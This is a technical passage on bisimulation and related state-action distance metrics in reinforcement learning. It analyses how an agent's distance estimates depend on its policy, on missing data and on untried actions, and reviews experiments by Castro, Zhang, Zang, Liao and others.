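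To evaluate "always b" from the 90/10 buffer, the agent would give b a weight of 10 in each state. A pair with two b's gets a weight of 100 and every other pair gets 0, so only 1% of pairs between x and y are useful. In ordinary value learning, 10% of the transitions from x would be useful, each with a weight of 10. Zhang and colleagues train on batches of 128 pairs. Even if all 128 compared x with y, about 28% of batches would contain no useful pair.

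In the remaining pairs, both rewards are 0 and the next states are g and h, so the target is the correct value, 0.9 · 10 = 9, without the error from sampled rewards. However, the estimate has high variance, which grows quickly as b becomes rarer. When b's share is 1%, a useful pair occurs once in 10,000 pairs and has a weight of 10,000. Capping the weights would reduce the variance but bias the estimate towards the old mixture. The agent also has to estimate each action's share in each state, and it cannot do this by counting if images rarely repeat.

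A model can also be used to evaluate the current policy, because it can predict the result of any action. Zhang and colleagues compare DBC with an earlier method by Castro, whose target uses the next states that the current policy's actions lead to. Agents trained with Castro's method learned to control the simulated body, but more slowly than those trained with DBC. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of actions, because Castro's method also uses a separate network to compute the distance. A target like Castro's requires the model to be accurate for the action the current policy chooses, and the model may have been trained on few or no examples of that action.

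### What the experiments measured

Castro and colleagues tested the MICo loss on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game. Adding it improved the overall score of all five agents they tested, which ranged from the basic DQN to some of the strongest agents of the time. On 12 simulated control tasks, SAC with the MICo loss did best. Replacing DBC's loss with the MICo loss raised DBC's performance to the level of plain SAC.

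Other comparisons rank the methods differently. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DBC did much better than its competitors when natural videos played in the background, but a method that reconstructs the image was generally best when the background was plain. Zang and colleagues found that SimSR beat both DBC and MICo on all five tasks in their main comparison. Liao and colleagues saw no clear gain from MICo over SAC.

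All of these results measure the reward the agents collected. An agent can score well with inaccurate distances, because it needs only a useful representation and can correct its policy through further trial and error. To test the distances more directly, Castro and colleagues built features from them in a small four-room grid world and used those features to predict state values. The reduced MICo distance did about as well as the π-bisimulation metric. But the values and the distances were for the same policy, as in the Garnet tests, so the result does not show how either distance performs after the policy changes.

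Zhang et al. and Zang et al. both ran the experiment that comes closest to testing changed behaviour. They trained a simulated walker to walk, froze its encoder (the part of the network that computes the embeddings), and trained new policies for standing and running on top of it. In Zang et al.'s version, the new agents did much better than SAC agents trained from scratch, and nearly as well as SimSR agents trained on each task from the start. The frozen representation therefore kept enough information for a different policy.

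Walking, standing and running depend on many of the same features of the body. Zhang and colleagues expect that a representation learned for walking would fail at picking up objects because it would ignore them. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) similarly argues that representations trained with a DBC-type loss mainly capture the features that the reward depends on, so they suit a known reward better than a task that may change.

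Luo and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing five metric-based methods on 370 combinations of task and distracting noise. Besides the reward, they measured how well each encoder filtered out the noise. SimSR did best with numerical observations, and a method called RAP did best with images. SAC and DeepMDP were surprisingly strong, although neither uses a metric loss. DeepMDP learns by predicting rewards and its own next embeddings.

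Much of SimSR's advantage on numerical states came from a similar prediction task and from giving all embeddings the same length. Luo and colleagues found that training encoders with the metric loss alone helped only marginally in filtering out noise. High scores for a metric-based method are therefore weak evidence that its distances are accurate.

Their theoretical analysis also shows why filtering out noise depends on the policy. The worst-case metric assigns distance zero to two observations that differ only in irrelevant noise. The π-bisimulation metric does so if the policy ignores the noise. For the MICo distance to do so, the policy and the transitions must generally also be deterministic.

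A replay buffer can break the condition for the π-bisimulation metric even if every policy that contributed data to it ignores the noise. If all the noon images of x come from "always a" and all the dusk images from "always b", the mixture behaves as though the light determined the action. The distance between the two versions of x is then 5, the same spurious value as between x and its copy x′.

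### Planning with data from random behaviour

Recent work still starts from the on-policy definition, even for agents that do not follow the evaluated policy. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts et al., 2026) uses this definition to train a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions so that an agent can plan. For a maze task, the training data are 2,000 trajectories of random actions. The agent then acts through a planner, which tries many action sequences in the model, takes the first action of the best one and plans again. The distance therefore describes random behaviour, even though the agent acts far from randomly.

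Toso and colleagues also leave out the reward term. The distance between two states is then γ times the distance between their next states, and the only exact solution is 0 for every pair, as it is for a policy that receives no reward. They acknowledge that the loss permits this collapse and add a term that keeps the embeddings spread out. Any nonzero distances therefore come from this term and from the task of predicting the next embedding.

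The method worked as intended. Its success rate did not fall across five changes to the maze's appearance, while that of DINO-WM, a similar world model without the metric, fell by 21.5% on average. The theoretical guarantee is less relevant to the planner, because it bounds differences in the cost of following the policy that generated the data.

Random behaviour has one advantage for an agent that may change its policy. If the four-state agent kept the reward term and filled its buffer with equal shares of a and b, it would learn a distance of more than 8 between x and y, which would reflect the effect of b. But the buffer would need to contain transitions under b from both x and y.

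## Actions the agent has not tried

An agent in y that is considering b can have two separate problems. Its distance may leave b out of the comparison, and its record may contain no transition under b from y. The first problem arises with the distances defined so far whenever the policy gives b zero probability. Under "always a", the π-bisimulation metric and the MICo distance between x and y would be 0 even if the agent had tried b a thousand times in both states. A different definition solves the first problem but not the second, because it adds no transitions to the record.

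### Letting the first action vary

A state-action distance compares pairs of a state and an action instead of states. The first action can be any action, and the evaluated policy π takes over from the next step:

G^π((s, a), (t, b)) = |R(s, a) − R(t, b)| + γ · (expected U^π(s′, t′))

Here s′ and t′ are independent draws of the next states, and U^π(s, t) is the average of G^π over the actions that π takes in s and t, also drawn independently. Liao and colleagues describe this as a state-action version of MICo, and for a deterministic policy U^π is exactly the MICo distance. Pavse and Hanna (2023), in *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation*, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same definition and prove that it bounds differences in action value:

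|Q^π(s, a) − Q^π(t, b)| ≤ G^π((s, a), (t, b))

The proof adds one step to the earlier results. Two action values differ by at most the difference in immediate reward plus γ times the expected difference in V^π between the next states, and U^π bounds that difference in V^π.

In the four-state example, action b gives a reward of 0 in both x and y and leads to g and h respectively, which are 10 apart under "always a". The distance between (x, b) and (y, b) is 0 + 0.9 · 10 = 9, which equals the difference between their action values, 9 and 0. The distance between (x, a) and (y, a) is still 0. A single distance between states could not express that x and y are alike for a but very different for b.

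A familiarity score can now apply to the proposed action. For example, the record might contain a in both states but b only in x. The pair (y, b) is 9 from (x, b) and 5 from both (x, a) and (y, a). Its score is 5 if the agent searches all recorded pairs and 9 if it searches only those with the same action. At a threshold of 1, the agent would ask for help either way.

Searching all pairs also solves the earlier problem with action labels. In the version of y with the action names swapped, b does what a does in x. The distance from (x, a) is 0 to b in that state and 5 to a, so the agent can tell which action to copy. Lax bisimulation can also match actions with different names, and according to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), its metric version can compare two MDPs with different sets of actions.

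Zhang, Wang and colleagues had another reason for comparing individual rewards in pairs before averaging. Averaging first over the policy's actions can hide real differences, as it did for state w. MICo training also compares individual rewards, as a side effect, when it uses sampled rewards. This comparison separates states where the policy already varies its actions, but it does not separate x and y under "always a", because U^π still averages only over actions that the policy takes.

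Their training method also adjusts a weight c as it learns, giving the reward difference weight 1 − c and the next-state distance weight c. If c settles at 0.5, the distance between (x, b) and (y, b) is 0.5. Dividing by the weight on rewards gives 1, far below the true difference in action value of 9. The proof of the value bound assumes that c = γ, so an agent that needs the bound would have to keep c fixed at γ.

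### Hazards that need two departures

The state-action distance allows one departure from the policy. Suppose the example also contains states x₀ and y₀, where a pays 0.5 and stays, while b pays 0 and leads to x and y respectively. An agent that takes b twice from x₀ reaches g, and one that does so from y₀ reaches h. Under "always a", however,

G((x₀, b), (y₀, b)) = 0 + 0.9 · U(x, y) = 0

The distance is 0 because the definition assumes that the agent will return to a after the first b. Under that assumption, a distance of 0 is correct, since b followed by a forever is worth 4.5 from both states. Adding more states in front of x₀ and y₀ creates hazards that take three or more departures to reach, and the distance between the first pair of states is 0 in every case.

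If the agent checks again before each action, the second check can still protect it. After taking b in y₀, the agent is in y, where the distance between (x, b) and (y, b) is 9 and it can still go back to a. In general, a distance of 0 means that taking the first action and then following the old policy has the same value in both states. An agent that can always return to the old policy therefore needs to check only one departure from it at a time.

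The protection is weaker for an agent that commits to a sequence of actions, or that takes the first step because of what it plans to do next. Taking b in x₀ is worthwhile only as a step towards g, because b followed by "always a" is worth 4.5 and staying is worth 5. An agent that copies the first half of this plan in y₀ and then stops loses 0.5, because it cannot return to y₀ and the best it can do from y is worth 5 one step later.

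The agent could instead compute the distance for the policy it plans to follow. Under "always b", x and y are 9 apart, so the distance between (x₀, b) and (y₀, b) is 0.9 · 9 = 8.1. With ordinary greedy improvement, the agent reaches this distance more gradually. It first adopts b in x, which puts x and y 5 apart and raises the distance between (x₀, b) and (y₀, b) to 4.5 before the agent considers b in x₀ in the next round. The agent needs to know where b leads from y to compute any of these numbers.

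### Old data and a new policy

The state-action distance makes it easier to evaluate a new policy from old data. A state distance learned from a replay buffer reflects the mixture of policies that filled the buffer, and correcting for this requires multiplying two probability ratios. The state-action distance compares state-action pairs, so the stored actions need no correction. The new policy matters only for the next actions, which the agent can sample from it directly. Pavse and Hanna point out that this works even when the policies that produced the data are unknown.

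It does require that the data cover the new policy. Pavse and Hanna assume that every action the new policy might take in a state has a positive probability of appearing with that state in the data. A record that never includes b in state y violates this assumption for the policy "always b".

Their experiments show both the benefit and the dependence on data. In a 3 × 3 grid where they could compute everything exactly, two state-action pairs were at distance 0 if and only if they had equal action values under the evaluated policy. A distance for the policy that had collected the data grouped the pairs differently. They then used learned distances to build features for fitted Q-evaluation, a standard algorithm that estimates a policy's value from stored transitions. The table gives the error as a share of the gap between the policy's true value and that of a random policy, for three simulated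 robots and three sources of data.

| Source of data | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | Hopper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random policy | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Mediocre policy | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Half mediocre policy, half evaluated policy | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

These features are a large improvement, since fitted Q-evaluation diverged on every Walker2D and Hopper dataset without them. But an error near 1 is about as bad as assuming the policy performs like a random one. The estimates were worst where the data contained the least behaviour from the evaluated policy. Pavse and Hanna suggest that random behaviour also contributes, because it earns similar rewards almost everywhere, which can make the learned distances collapse.

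### Training without error on an incomplete record

Missing data is more dangerous because it may not cause a large training error, as Zang, Li and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The paper investigates why methods like SimSR, which two of the researchers had also developed, often do badly in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything new.

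The residual is the gap between the network's distance for two recorded states and the training target, which includes the network's distance for the next states. The learned distance is exact if the residual is zero for every pair of states that two runs of the policy could reach. According to Proposition 4 of the paper, if some of those next states are missing from the dataset, the residual can be zero for every recorded pair while the distance is wrong.

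The example uses two recorded transitions with reward 0 and no data on what happens after the next states. With γ = 0.9, suppose the network assigns a distance of 9 to the two starting states and 10 to the two next states. The target is 0 + 0.9 · 10 = 9, so the residual is zero. If the rewards are the same from then on, the true distance is 0 and the network's error is 9. The same construction gives any error C if the network assigns a distance of C to the starting states and C/γ to the next states, because no recorded transition limits the distance between the next states.

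An error of this kind produces a false alarm, but it is just as easy to construct one that hides a real difference. Suppose the agent has recorded b from both x and y but has no data on the rewards in g and h. A network that puts g and h at distance 0, and also (x, b) and (y, b), has no residual on this comparison, although the true distance is 9. In y, neither the low training error nor the agent's experience with b would reveal the mistake.

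The record in the four-state example is even less complete because it lacks the transition from y under b. The pair (y, b) therefore never appears on the left of a training equation, and any distance the network gives for it comes from generalizing from other pairs.

Zang and colleagues also measured the gap between residual and error. They recorded 10,000 transitions from a trained agent and randomly sampled between 100 and 2,000 of them. The mean squared residual was at most 0.0032, while the mean squared error of the distance was between 0.28 and 0.29 for every sample size. Even the largest sample left most next states uncovered, because a sample of 2,000 has about a 20% chance of including the next transition for one state and about a 4% chance of including it for both states in a pair.

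The size of the measured error is less certain. Zang and colleagues could not compute the true distance, so they used the value gap between the two states instead, which they say should equal the distance in a deterministic environment. The distance can be larger even there, as in the earlier example where x and y had the same value but received their rewards in a different pattern. Part of the measured error may therefore be a real difference between the distance and the value gap.

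### The largest distance over recorded actions

Zang and colleagues' remedy is to replace the average over recorded actions with an expectile. An expectile is the number m that minimizes the expected squared error when errors from values above m get weight τ and errors from values below m get weight 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5 it is the ordinary mean. If half of the targets for a pair of states are 0 and half are 9, the expectile is 9τ, which is 4.5 at τ = 0.5, 5.4 at τ = 0.6 and close to 9 when τ is close to 1.

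Zang and colleagues prove that in a deterministic MDP, as τ approaches 1, the distance between two states approaches the largest state-action distance over all actions that the dataset contains in each state. The same maximum applies at every later step. This comparison is pessimistic and uses only recorded actions, so in principle computing it never requires guessing the effect of an action that nobody has taken.

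For the same reason, the limit gives an agent no warning about b in y. Suppose the dataset contains both actions in x and in g, but only a in y. The limiting distance between x and y is 5, from comparing b in x with a in y, no matter where b leads from y. The distance from x to itself is also 5, because the definition allows a in one copy of x to be compared with b in the other. The score for y is therefore no higher than the score for x, where the agent has tried both actions. The distance between x and y rises to 9.5 only after the dataset includes b in y and what follows in h.

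The expectile also doesn't remove the counterexample behind Proposition 4. With one recorded transition from each state, there is only one target, and every expectile of a single number is that number, so the distances of 9 and 10 still give zero training error at any τ. The limit theorem avoids the counterexample by using only next states with recorded actions, but the training code that Zang and colleagues describe uses the network's distance for all next states.

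On D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, Zang and colleagues set τ far below 1, using 0.6 for SimSR and 0.7 for MICo. When they varied τ, performance improved gradually up to 0.6 and dropped sharply at 0.7, possibly because the value estimates became too large. The theorem therefore describes the distance in a setting well outside the range that worked.

The D4RL tests covered 12 datasets from three simulated robots, with ten runs each. Zang and colleagues trained an encoder first, froze it and then trained a policy on its output. Standard SimSR failed on almost every dataset. Rescaling the rewards to suit its cosine distance made it perform as well as a baseline that used the raw states, and the expectile improved it further. The expectile also improved MICo, but rescaling the rewards did not.

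On Visual D4RL, where the agent sees images, the changes raised SimSR's total score over eight datasets by roughly a sixth and MICo's by about a fifth. The improved SimSR had the highest total of the methods tested, though it was not the best on every dataset. These gains are good evidence that the expectile helps the agent learn useful features, but weaker evidence that it fixes the missing-data problem, because the experiments did not measure whether the distances became more accurate.

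### Staying close to recorded actions

An offline agent can also use a distance to avoid actions that the data do not cover. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning* (Dadashi, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2021) scores each state-action pair by its distance from the nearest recorded pair. During training, the policy receives a bonus that shrinks as this distance grows, which steers it toward actions similar to those in the data.

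Their distance does not depend on the agent's policy. For deterministic transitions to s′ and t′, it solves

d((s, a), (t, b)) = |R(s, a) − R(t, b)| + γ · (average of d((s′, u), (t′, u)) over all actions u)

Each action u has the same weight, and both copies take the same action. The distance therefore compares what happens after the first action if the agent then acts at random. Sharing the action keeps the distance from any pair to itself at zero, unlike the version with independent actions. It also avoids the earlier false alarms, in which identical states appeared different because the policy acted differently in them.

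Under this distance, x and y are 8.2 apart on average when both copies take the same random action. The table below compares this distance with the state-action distance under "always a".

| Pairs compared | Under "always a" | Under random actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (x, a) and (y, a) | 0 | 7.4 |
| (x, b) and (y, b) | 9 | 9 |
| (x₀, b) and (y₀, b) | 0 | 7.4 |

The main advantage, shown in the last row, is that random actions sometimes include a second b, so the distance can reflect hazards that arise only after several departures. The drawback, shown in the first row, is a false alarm for an agent that will keep taking a. Pavse and Hanna found a related problem in their grid, where the random-action distance grouped pairs incorrectly for evaluating a particular policy.

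Averaging over random actions also gives little weight to hazards that the agent reaches only through a precise sequence of actions. Suppose there are ten actions, and after the first step the agent must take four particular actions in a row to reach a trap. A random agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing this. If a single wrong action rules out the trap, the trap adds at most 0.0006 to the distance at γ = 0.9. The distance also doesn't bound value differences under other policies. Under "always b", the values of b in x₀ and y₀ differ by 8.1, which is more than the distance of 7.4.

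The convergence proof for learning this distance from samples requires a deterministic environment and a nonzero probability of sampling every combination of state-action pairs. An offline dataset rarely provides that coverage. The training targets use the network's distance estimates for random actions in the next states, including actions nobody took there. Dadashi and colleagues argue that these estimates are unlikely to grow out of control because training minimizes a non-negative quantity. This is a reason to expect stable training, but the distance could still be wrong for an untried action.

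They also warn that the method may treat different pairs as alike when rewards are rare or coverage is poor. In their grid example, states far from the only reward ended up close together. The 2025 survey describes an "action-bisimulation" metric that replaces the reward term with one learned by predicting which action led from one state to the next. This could distinguish states even when there are no rewards, but a model trained on recorded actions still has no examples of action b in state y.

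Dadashi and colleagues tested their method on D4RL with ten runs per dataset. They also tried a version that measured closeness by Euclidean distance and one with no bonus. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) is an established offline method that lowers the value estimates of actions outside the data. The table gives average scores on a scale where about 100 is expert performance.

| Method | Locomotion | Hand manipulation |
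| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned distance | 48.0 | 45.0 |
| Euclidean distance | 47.0 | 43.2 |
| No bonus | 7.3 | −0.6 |
| CQL | 52.3 | 40.3 |

Staying near the data greatly improved the results, but the learned distance was only one or two points better than the Euclidean one, well within the variation between runs. Dadashi and colleagues expect a larger advantage with images, where Euclidean distance is a poor measure of similarity, but they did not test this. Like the other methods, theirs also performed poorly on the random datasets and most of those collected from human operators.

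More recent work has used state-action distances mainly for agents that keep collecting data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested theirs on simulated control and robot-arm tasks, where the agent could try an action and correct any mistake. They report that agents performed better with this distance than with the original MICo and SimSR targets.

### What trying b in x reveals about y

Two environments could differ only in where b leads from y, which is h in the first, as before, and g in the second. An agent that has tried a in both x and y, but b only in x, has the same record in both environments. The true distance between (x, b) and (y, b) under "always a" is 9 in the first and 0 in the second. Any method that uses only the record must give the same estimate for both, so it is wrong by at least 4.5 in one of them, even if the agent collects more transitions of the same kind.

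If the agent knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, it can only bound the distance by 10. It could use this maximum for every untried action and always ask. Missing transitions would then never make a state look falsely familiar, but what the agent learns about b in x would never help it in any other state, even an exact copy of x.

To infer more, the agent needs an assumption that connects what it can observe in y with what b does there. It could assume that similar states respond similarly to every action. Suppose that when two states are δ apart in some encoding, any action gives them rewards within K · δ of each other and next states within K · δ under U^π. The state-action distance for the same action is then at most (1 + γ) · K · δ. With γ = 0.9, K = 2 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.38, so an agent with a threshold of 1 would copy b without asking.

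The encoding must already separate x from y, for example because a designer knows which visible features affect b. The agent cannot confirm this from its record of a. The policy-dependent distance cannot serve as the encoding, because under "always a" the distance between x and y is 0. The assumption would then imply that b has identical consequences in both states, whatever the value of K.

If the agent has data on many pairs of states that looked alike under a, a weaker option is to check how often they were also alike under b. Suppose 100 such pairs contain no exception. If they are independent and typical of the pairs the agent will meet, it can be about 95% confident that the true exception rate is below 3%. However, someone had to take b in all of those states to collect the data, and a 3% chance of ending up in h may still be too high.

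## Distances that cover many policies at once

An agent that doesn't know which policy it will follow next could use a distance that covers all of them. The oldest option is the worst-case bisimulation metric, which doesn't depend on the policy because it takes the largest difference over all actions at every step. Under this metric, the distance between x and y is already 9 while the agent follows "always a", and it stays at 9 however the policy changes.

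In the four-state example, the metric covers every change of policy described earlier. The other worst-case distances are 5 from x to g, 9 from x to h, 10 from y to g, 5 from y to h and 10 from g to h. Each equals the pair's largest π-bisimulation distance across the policies "always a", "b in x only" and "b in x and y".

The metric also reflects hazards that an agent can reach only by departing from the current policy several times. For x₀ and y₀, where b leads to x and y respectively, the state-action distance for b under "always a" was 0, but the worst-case distance is 0.9 · 9 = 8.1. Each further pair of states in front multiplies the distance by 0.9, so it falls below a threshold of 1 only at the 21st pair. An agent that starts there gets no warning at first, but the distance rises above the threshold after one step towards the hazard, when the agent can still avoid h.

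### Where the guarantee stops

The metric bounds differences in optimal value, but not differences in value under every policy. The identical states w and w′ had different values when the policy acted differently in each. Castro and colleagues give an example in which the value difference exceeds the distance by a factor k, which can be arbitrarily large.

An example with two states reproduces those numbers. Action a gives a reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, action b gives k in both, and neither action changes the state. The metric compares the two states under the same action. Their rewards differ by 1 per step under a and not at all under b, so the distance is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9. A policy that takes b in the first state and a in the second receives k per step in the first and nothing in the second, so the values differ by 10k. With k = 100 and rewards rescaled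 to lie between 0 and 1, the distance is 0.1 and the values differ by 10.

The distance of 0.1 describes the environment accurately here, because each action has nearly the same result in both states. An agent that has tried a in the first state can use this distance to predict what a does in the second. The agent makes a mistake only if it concludes that the two states have the same value without checking that it acts the same way in both.

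This suggests a condition under which the worst-case metric d does bound the π-bisimulation metric d^π: the policy chooses its actions with the same probabilities in every state. Let p(u) be the probability of action u. The proof has three steps:

1. The difference between two average rewards is at most the average of the differences. So |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| is at most the average of |R(s, u) − R(t, u)| over actions u drawn from p.
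2. Two copies of the environment can draw the same action u and then use the best coupling for u. This is one way of coupling P^π(s) with P^π(t), so the Wasserstein distance between them is at most the average of the Wasserstein distances for the individual actions.
3. Start the iteration for d^π at zero, where it is nowhere above d. If it is nowhere above d after n rounds, then after the next round it is at most the average over u of |R(s, u) − R(t, u)| + γ · W(d)(P(s, u), P(t, u)). An average cannot exceed its largest term, and the largest term is d(s, t).

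Therefore d^π(s, t) ≤ d(s, t) for every pair of states, so d also bounds the difference in V^π. "Always a", "always b" and the policy that takes b 10% of the time all satisfy the condition. Their distances between x and y are 0, 9 and 4.74.

The same proof works if the probabilities change from one step to the next, as long as they don't depend on the state. The metric therefore also covers an agent that copies a sequence of actions. If the agent copies "b, then b" from x₀ to y₀, it ends up in h instead of g and loses 8.1, which equals the distance between x₀ and y₀.

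If the policy violates the condition slightly, the bound gains an extra term. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the action probabilities in any two states differ by at most η in total variation. The two copies can then take the same action with probability at least 1 − η, and a mismatch adds at most 1/(1 − γ) to the distance. The induction gives d^π ≤ d + η/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9, η = 0.01 adds 1 to the bound. η = 0.1 adds 10, which makes the bound useless because no distance can exceed 10.

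Most improved policies violate the condition, because the best action depends on the state. In a related result, Le Lan and colleagues prove that if a continuous state space is connected and the actions are discrete, a deterministic policy that varies continuously with the state must take the same action everywhere. Any other deterministic policy switches actions at some boundary, and neighbouring states on either side can have very different values under that policy.

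The condition isn't enough for the MICo distance, which also includes the randomness in the policy's choice of actions. Under the 10% policy, the MICo distance from x to itself is 1.73, while the worst-case distance is 0.

### What pessimism costs

Castro objects that the metric is too pessimistic, since his two states with differently named good actions lie 10K apart despite having the same optimal value. The large distance is justified if the agent copies the label a from the first state to the second, because it then takes the bad action. It is too pessimistic for an agent that can tell which action in one state corresponds to which in the other.

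A clearer drawback is that actions a sensible agent would not repeat can increase the distance. The states x and g have optimal values of 9 and 10, but they are 5 apart because the metric covers a policy that takes a in x forever and never moves to g.

Castro reports that the metric gave poor results when he and Doina Precup used it for policy transfer in 2010. In policy transfer, an agent in a new problem finds the most similar state in a problem it has already solved and copies the action that worked there. A metric that compares states under all actions can match two states that are similar under bad actions but have different best actions.

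Le Lan and colleagues found that the worst-case metric has weaknesses even within a single problem. They generated 100 Garnet MDPs, each with 200 states and 5 actions. In 50 trials per MDP, they treated a random share of the states as known and gave every other state the optimal value of its nearest known neighbour. The worst-case metric produced larger errors than both lax bisimulation, which can match differently named actions, and a distance built directly from optimal action values.

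The test resembles what an agent that can ask for help does when it looks up the nearest state in its record. Multiplying all distances by a constant would not change which neighbour is nearest, so the errors show that the metric often ranks neighbours badly, not just that its distances are large. However, the test requires copying a value for every state, whereas such an agent would skip the copies with the largest distances. The test doesn't measure how much skipping them would reduce the errors.

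Albers, Suau and Oliehoek (2021), in *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations*, give a reason to keep all actions in the comparison. A representation based on a policy-dependent distance may make too few distinctions to predict the reward and next state for every action, and would then remain useful after fewer kinds of change to the environment. Their ideal is a network whose internal distances between states are proportional to the worst-case metric.

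To see whether ordinary training produces such a network, Albers and colleagues trained DQN agents on a 3 × 3 grid. The agent could move forward or rotate, and its observations included an irrelevant feature with five possible values. During training, the correlation between the network's distances and the worst-case metric rose, then fell as the network increasingly grouped states by their optimal action values. It never reached 1. Their results suggest that staying closer to the worst-case metric can help an agent handle new values of the irrelevant feature and modified dynamics, although the tests used small problems. An agent that measured familiarity in its own hidden layer could therefore lose some of the metric's distinctions between states as its policy improved.

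### Matching actions with different names

Lax bisimulation allows actions with different names to match. Two states are lax-bisimilar if every action in either state has a counterpart in the other with the same reward and the same probability of leading into each class of lax-bisimilar states.

The metric version, d_lax, starts from a distance between state-action pairs:

δ((s, a), (t, b)) = |R(s, a) − R(t, b)| + γ · W(d_lax)(P(s, a), P(t, b))

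The distance d_lax(s, t) is defined by matching each action in s with the closest action in t, and each action in t with the closest action in s. Its value is the largest distance among these matches. In Castro's example, the good actions match each other, as do the bad ones, so the distance falls from 10K to 0.

The lax bisimulation distance between x and y stays at 9. The closest match for b in x is b in y, at a distance of 9, because a in y is 9.5 away. Lax bisimulation therefore still detects the hazard. It also keeps the false alarm for an agent that will continue to take a in both states, because it removes errors caused by action names but not errors caused by actions the agent will never take.

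The change also weakens the guarantee. Le Lan and colleagues list lax bisimulation as bounding differences in optimal state value but not in optimal action value. For example, the lax distance between y and the version of y with its action names swapped is 0, and both have an optimal value of 5, but action a is worth 5 in y and 0 in the swapped version. As with the π-bisimulation metric, an agent would have to translate actions before copying them from one state to the other.

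The nearest-neighbour tests fit this pattern. Lax bisimulation did best when Le Lan and colleagues copied optimal state values from the nearest known state. When they instead copied each action's value to the action with the same name, lax bisimulation's error fell only in proportion to the share of known states, so it generalized poorly to the unknown ones.

### The conservative state-action discrepancy

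Lax bisimulation still requires a Wasserstein distance for every pair of actions, and a maximum over actions is hard to compute when actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Liao and colleagues propose a policy-independent distance that avoids the transport problem and can handle continuous actions. They call it the conservative state-action discrepancy, and define it through two equations:

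D((s, a), (t, b)) = |R(s, a) − R(t, b)| + γ · (expected D(s′, t′), drawn independently)

D(s, t) = max over actions u of D((s, u), (t, u))

The two copies can take different first actions, but after that they take the same action at each step, chosen to make their futures as different as possible. If they could take different actions at every step, even identical states would be far apart, as in the limit of the expectile method described earlier.

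When transitions are deterministic, D(s, t) is the worst-case bisimulation metric. D(x, y) and the distance between (x, b) and (y, b) are therefore both 9. The distance between (x, a) and (y, a) is 0.9 · 9 = 8.1 because the agent could still take b later. Under "always a" this distance is 0, so 8.1 overstates the difference for an agent that will keep taking a. When transitions are random, the independent draws make self-distances positive again. For example, a state that leads to g or h with equal probability is at distance 4.5 from itself.

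The distance bounds differences in optimal action values: |Q∗(s, a) − Q∗(t, b)| ≤ D((s, a), (t, b)). This guarantee applies when an agent takes one action and then behaves optimally, perhaps because a mentor takes over, but not when the agent continues with its own flawed policy and that policy acts differently in the two states.

Liao and colleagues show that the discrepancy is an optimal value in an MDP whose states are pairs of states. At each step, a controller picks one action for both states in the pair and receives the absolute difference between their rewards. D(s, t) is the most it can earn starting from (s, t). The MICo distance is the value of a fixed policy in an MDP of this kind. Liao and colleagues describe the controller's action set as all pairs of actions, but their equations allow only matching pairs after the first step, and the interpretation holds only with that restriction.

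This makes it possible to learn the discrepancy with a version of Q-learning, a standard method for estimating optimal action values. Liao and colleagues call it Q²-learning. Each update takes two stored transitions, one from (s, a) to s′ with reward r and one from (t, b) to t′ with reward q, and moves the estimate for the two pairs towards

|r − q| + γ · max over u of D((s′, u), (t′, u))

The stored actions can come from any policy, so this target needs no correction for a mixture of past policies. With continuous actions, a second network learns to propose the action u that most separates the two next states. The distance is the sum of absolute differences between the embeddings of the two state-action pairs, so it is symmetric, and the distance from any pair to itself is zero.

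The maximum still requires data on every action, as Castro's earlier sampling method for the worst-case metric shows. The method starts with all distances at zero and repeatedly draws two transitions with the same action. If the reward difference plus the discounted distance between the next states is larger than the current estimate for the starting states, the method raises that estimate. In a deterministic environment, the estimates converge to the true metric if every such pair of transitions keeps being drawn. An agent that has never taken b in y can only compare x and y under a, which gives 0.9 · 0 = 0, so its estimate stays at 0 instead of rising to 9.

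Neural networks can instead overestimate distances. When Castro trained one to approximate the worst-case metric on a grid with 31 states, taking the maximum tended to push estimates above their true values, and training stopped before this became severe. Overestimates would cause false alarms where the agent has data, but they would not guarantee a warning where it has none.

### Does pessimism harm learning?

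In reply to the charge of pessimism, Liao and colleagues say that earlier work showed harm only in transfer. They found no theory or experiments showing that pessimism harms an agent learning a policy online. To test whether it does, they added Q²-learning to SAC on the eight control tasks described earlier, with 500,000 steps per run. They compared the average score of the middle half of all runs, which limits the influence of outliers.

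Q²-learning scored highest with both backgrounds. It led clearly with the plain background and by less with the distracting videos, where Liao and colleagues describe it as competitive with the other metric-based methods. DBC still produced more near-perfect runs because it succeeded at spinning the object, but Q²-learning did better across most of the range of scores.

Liao and colleagues helped isolate the role of the policy by also training a state-action version of MICo, which uses a similar network but averages over the policy's actions instead of taking a maximum. This version did not substantially improve on ordinary MICo, so comparing state-action pairs does not by itself explain the gain.

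In another version, the encoder learned from the network that proposes the separating action. This version performed badly, and Liao and colleagues conclude that a distance between states alone is not enough. But that network is trained to make distances as large as possible, so the poor performance might instead come from its training signal distorting the encoder.

These results support the reply within its limited scope, since pessimism did not prevent a metric from helping SAC in these tasks. However, Le Lan and colleagues had already found drawbacks outside transfer in their nearest-neighbour tests, though not in online learning. When an agent asks for help, pessimism also takes up a mentor's time with every false alarm, which neither set of experiments measured.

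### Value differences over all policies

Another way to cover many policies is to compare values directly. Le Lan and colleagues define the distance between s and t as the largest difference |Q^π(s, a) − Q^π(t, a)| over all policies π and all actions a. They recommend it when the sequence of policies an algorithm will go through is unknown. They also consider simpler versions that use only one policy or only the optimal action values.

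All of these distances put x and y 9 apart, because b is worth 9 in x and 0 in y under every policy. Even the version for "always a" gives 9, because it compares the values of actions that the policy doesn't take. An agent that has never tried b in y would still have to guess its value there.

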